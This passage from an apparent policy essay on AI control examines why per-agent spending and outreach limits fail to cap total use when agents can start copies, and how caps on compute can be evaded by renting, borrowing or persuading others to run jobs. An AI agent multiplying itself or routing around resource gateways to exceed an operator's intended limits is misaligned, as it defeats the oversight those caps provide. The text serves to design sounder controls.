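total use = number of agents × use per agent

If an operator allows each agent to spend $500 and approach 100 new people a week, 1,000 copies can together spend $500,000 and approach 100,000 people a week without any of them exceeding its limit. This is possible because a per-agent limit doesn't cap the number of agents. SALT I left the opposite gap, since it capped the number of launchers but not what each could carry.

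The farmer who registered wells in his cousins' names needed three cousins to do it, but an agent with permission to start other agents needs only enough compute to run them. By Whitfill and Wu's formula, a company that can run 10,000 copies will be able to run 20,000 on the same chips once its algorithms are twice as efficient. Total use could then double even if the limit per agent stayed the same.

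Output doesn't grow in proportion to the number of copies, because copies get in each other's way and repeat each other's work. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising research effort to a power λ that is no greater than 1. They don't estimate λ, but if it were 0.5, 1,000 copies would achieve about 32 times as much as one, which is still far more than the limit per agent was supposed to allow.

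A per-agent limit is more effective when a task can't be divided. An agent with $500 can't pay a $50,000 deposit, and the seller may refuse to accept it as a hundred payments from a hundred agents. A per-agent limit also reduces the damage from accidents, since a faulty agent can lose only its own allowance. These are good reasons to keep such limits, as long as the operator doesn't mistake them for a cap on total spending.

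The operator can close the gap by making copies share one allowance instead of giving each a new one. With RSIGym's single key, for example, an agent that started ten helpers through the platform would have had to share its $500 with them. An outside authority has a harder task because it must work out which agents belong together, much as a bank has to connect several deposits made for one customer. If two operators run copies of the same model for the same client, neither operator's records show the combined total.

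### When a partial cap limits the outcome

A partial cap can set a reliable maximum if the metered resource is essential, meaning that no plan for reaching the outcome works without it. The authority has to judge this for a particular outcome, since no resource is essential to everything. For example, training a very large model takes a great deal of compute, so a cap on compute can limit it. But a cap on robots does not prevent an outcome that a hired person could bring about by hand.

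The uncapped resources must also be weak substitutes for the capped one. An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 gives a useful ceiling, but one of 0.9 gives hardly any, so the authority needs a fairly precise estimate. Whitfill and Wu's range, from about zero to 2.58, is much too wide. Without a good estimate, the authority can watch for signs of substitution, as a fisheries inspector might by recording gear as well as tonnage. If use of the other inputs rises after the cap begins, the cap is probably becoming less effective.

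Gateways have to cover every way of converting other resources into the capped one. A limit on buying chips fails if the agent can rent them, borrow them or persuade somebody to run a job as a favour. Any amount the agent obtains outside the gateways raises the ceiling in proportion. If a cap allows 100 units and the agent obtains another 20 undetected, a ceiling of 200 rises to 240.

The cap has to apply to the total across all copies and accounts under common control. If the authority finds only four in every five copies, and the undetected copies use as much as the others, actual use will be a quarter higher than metered use.
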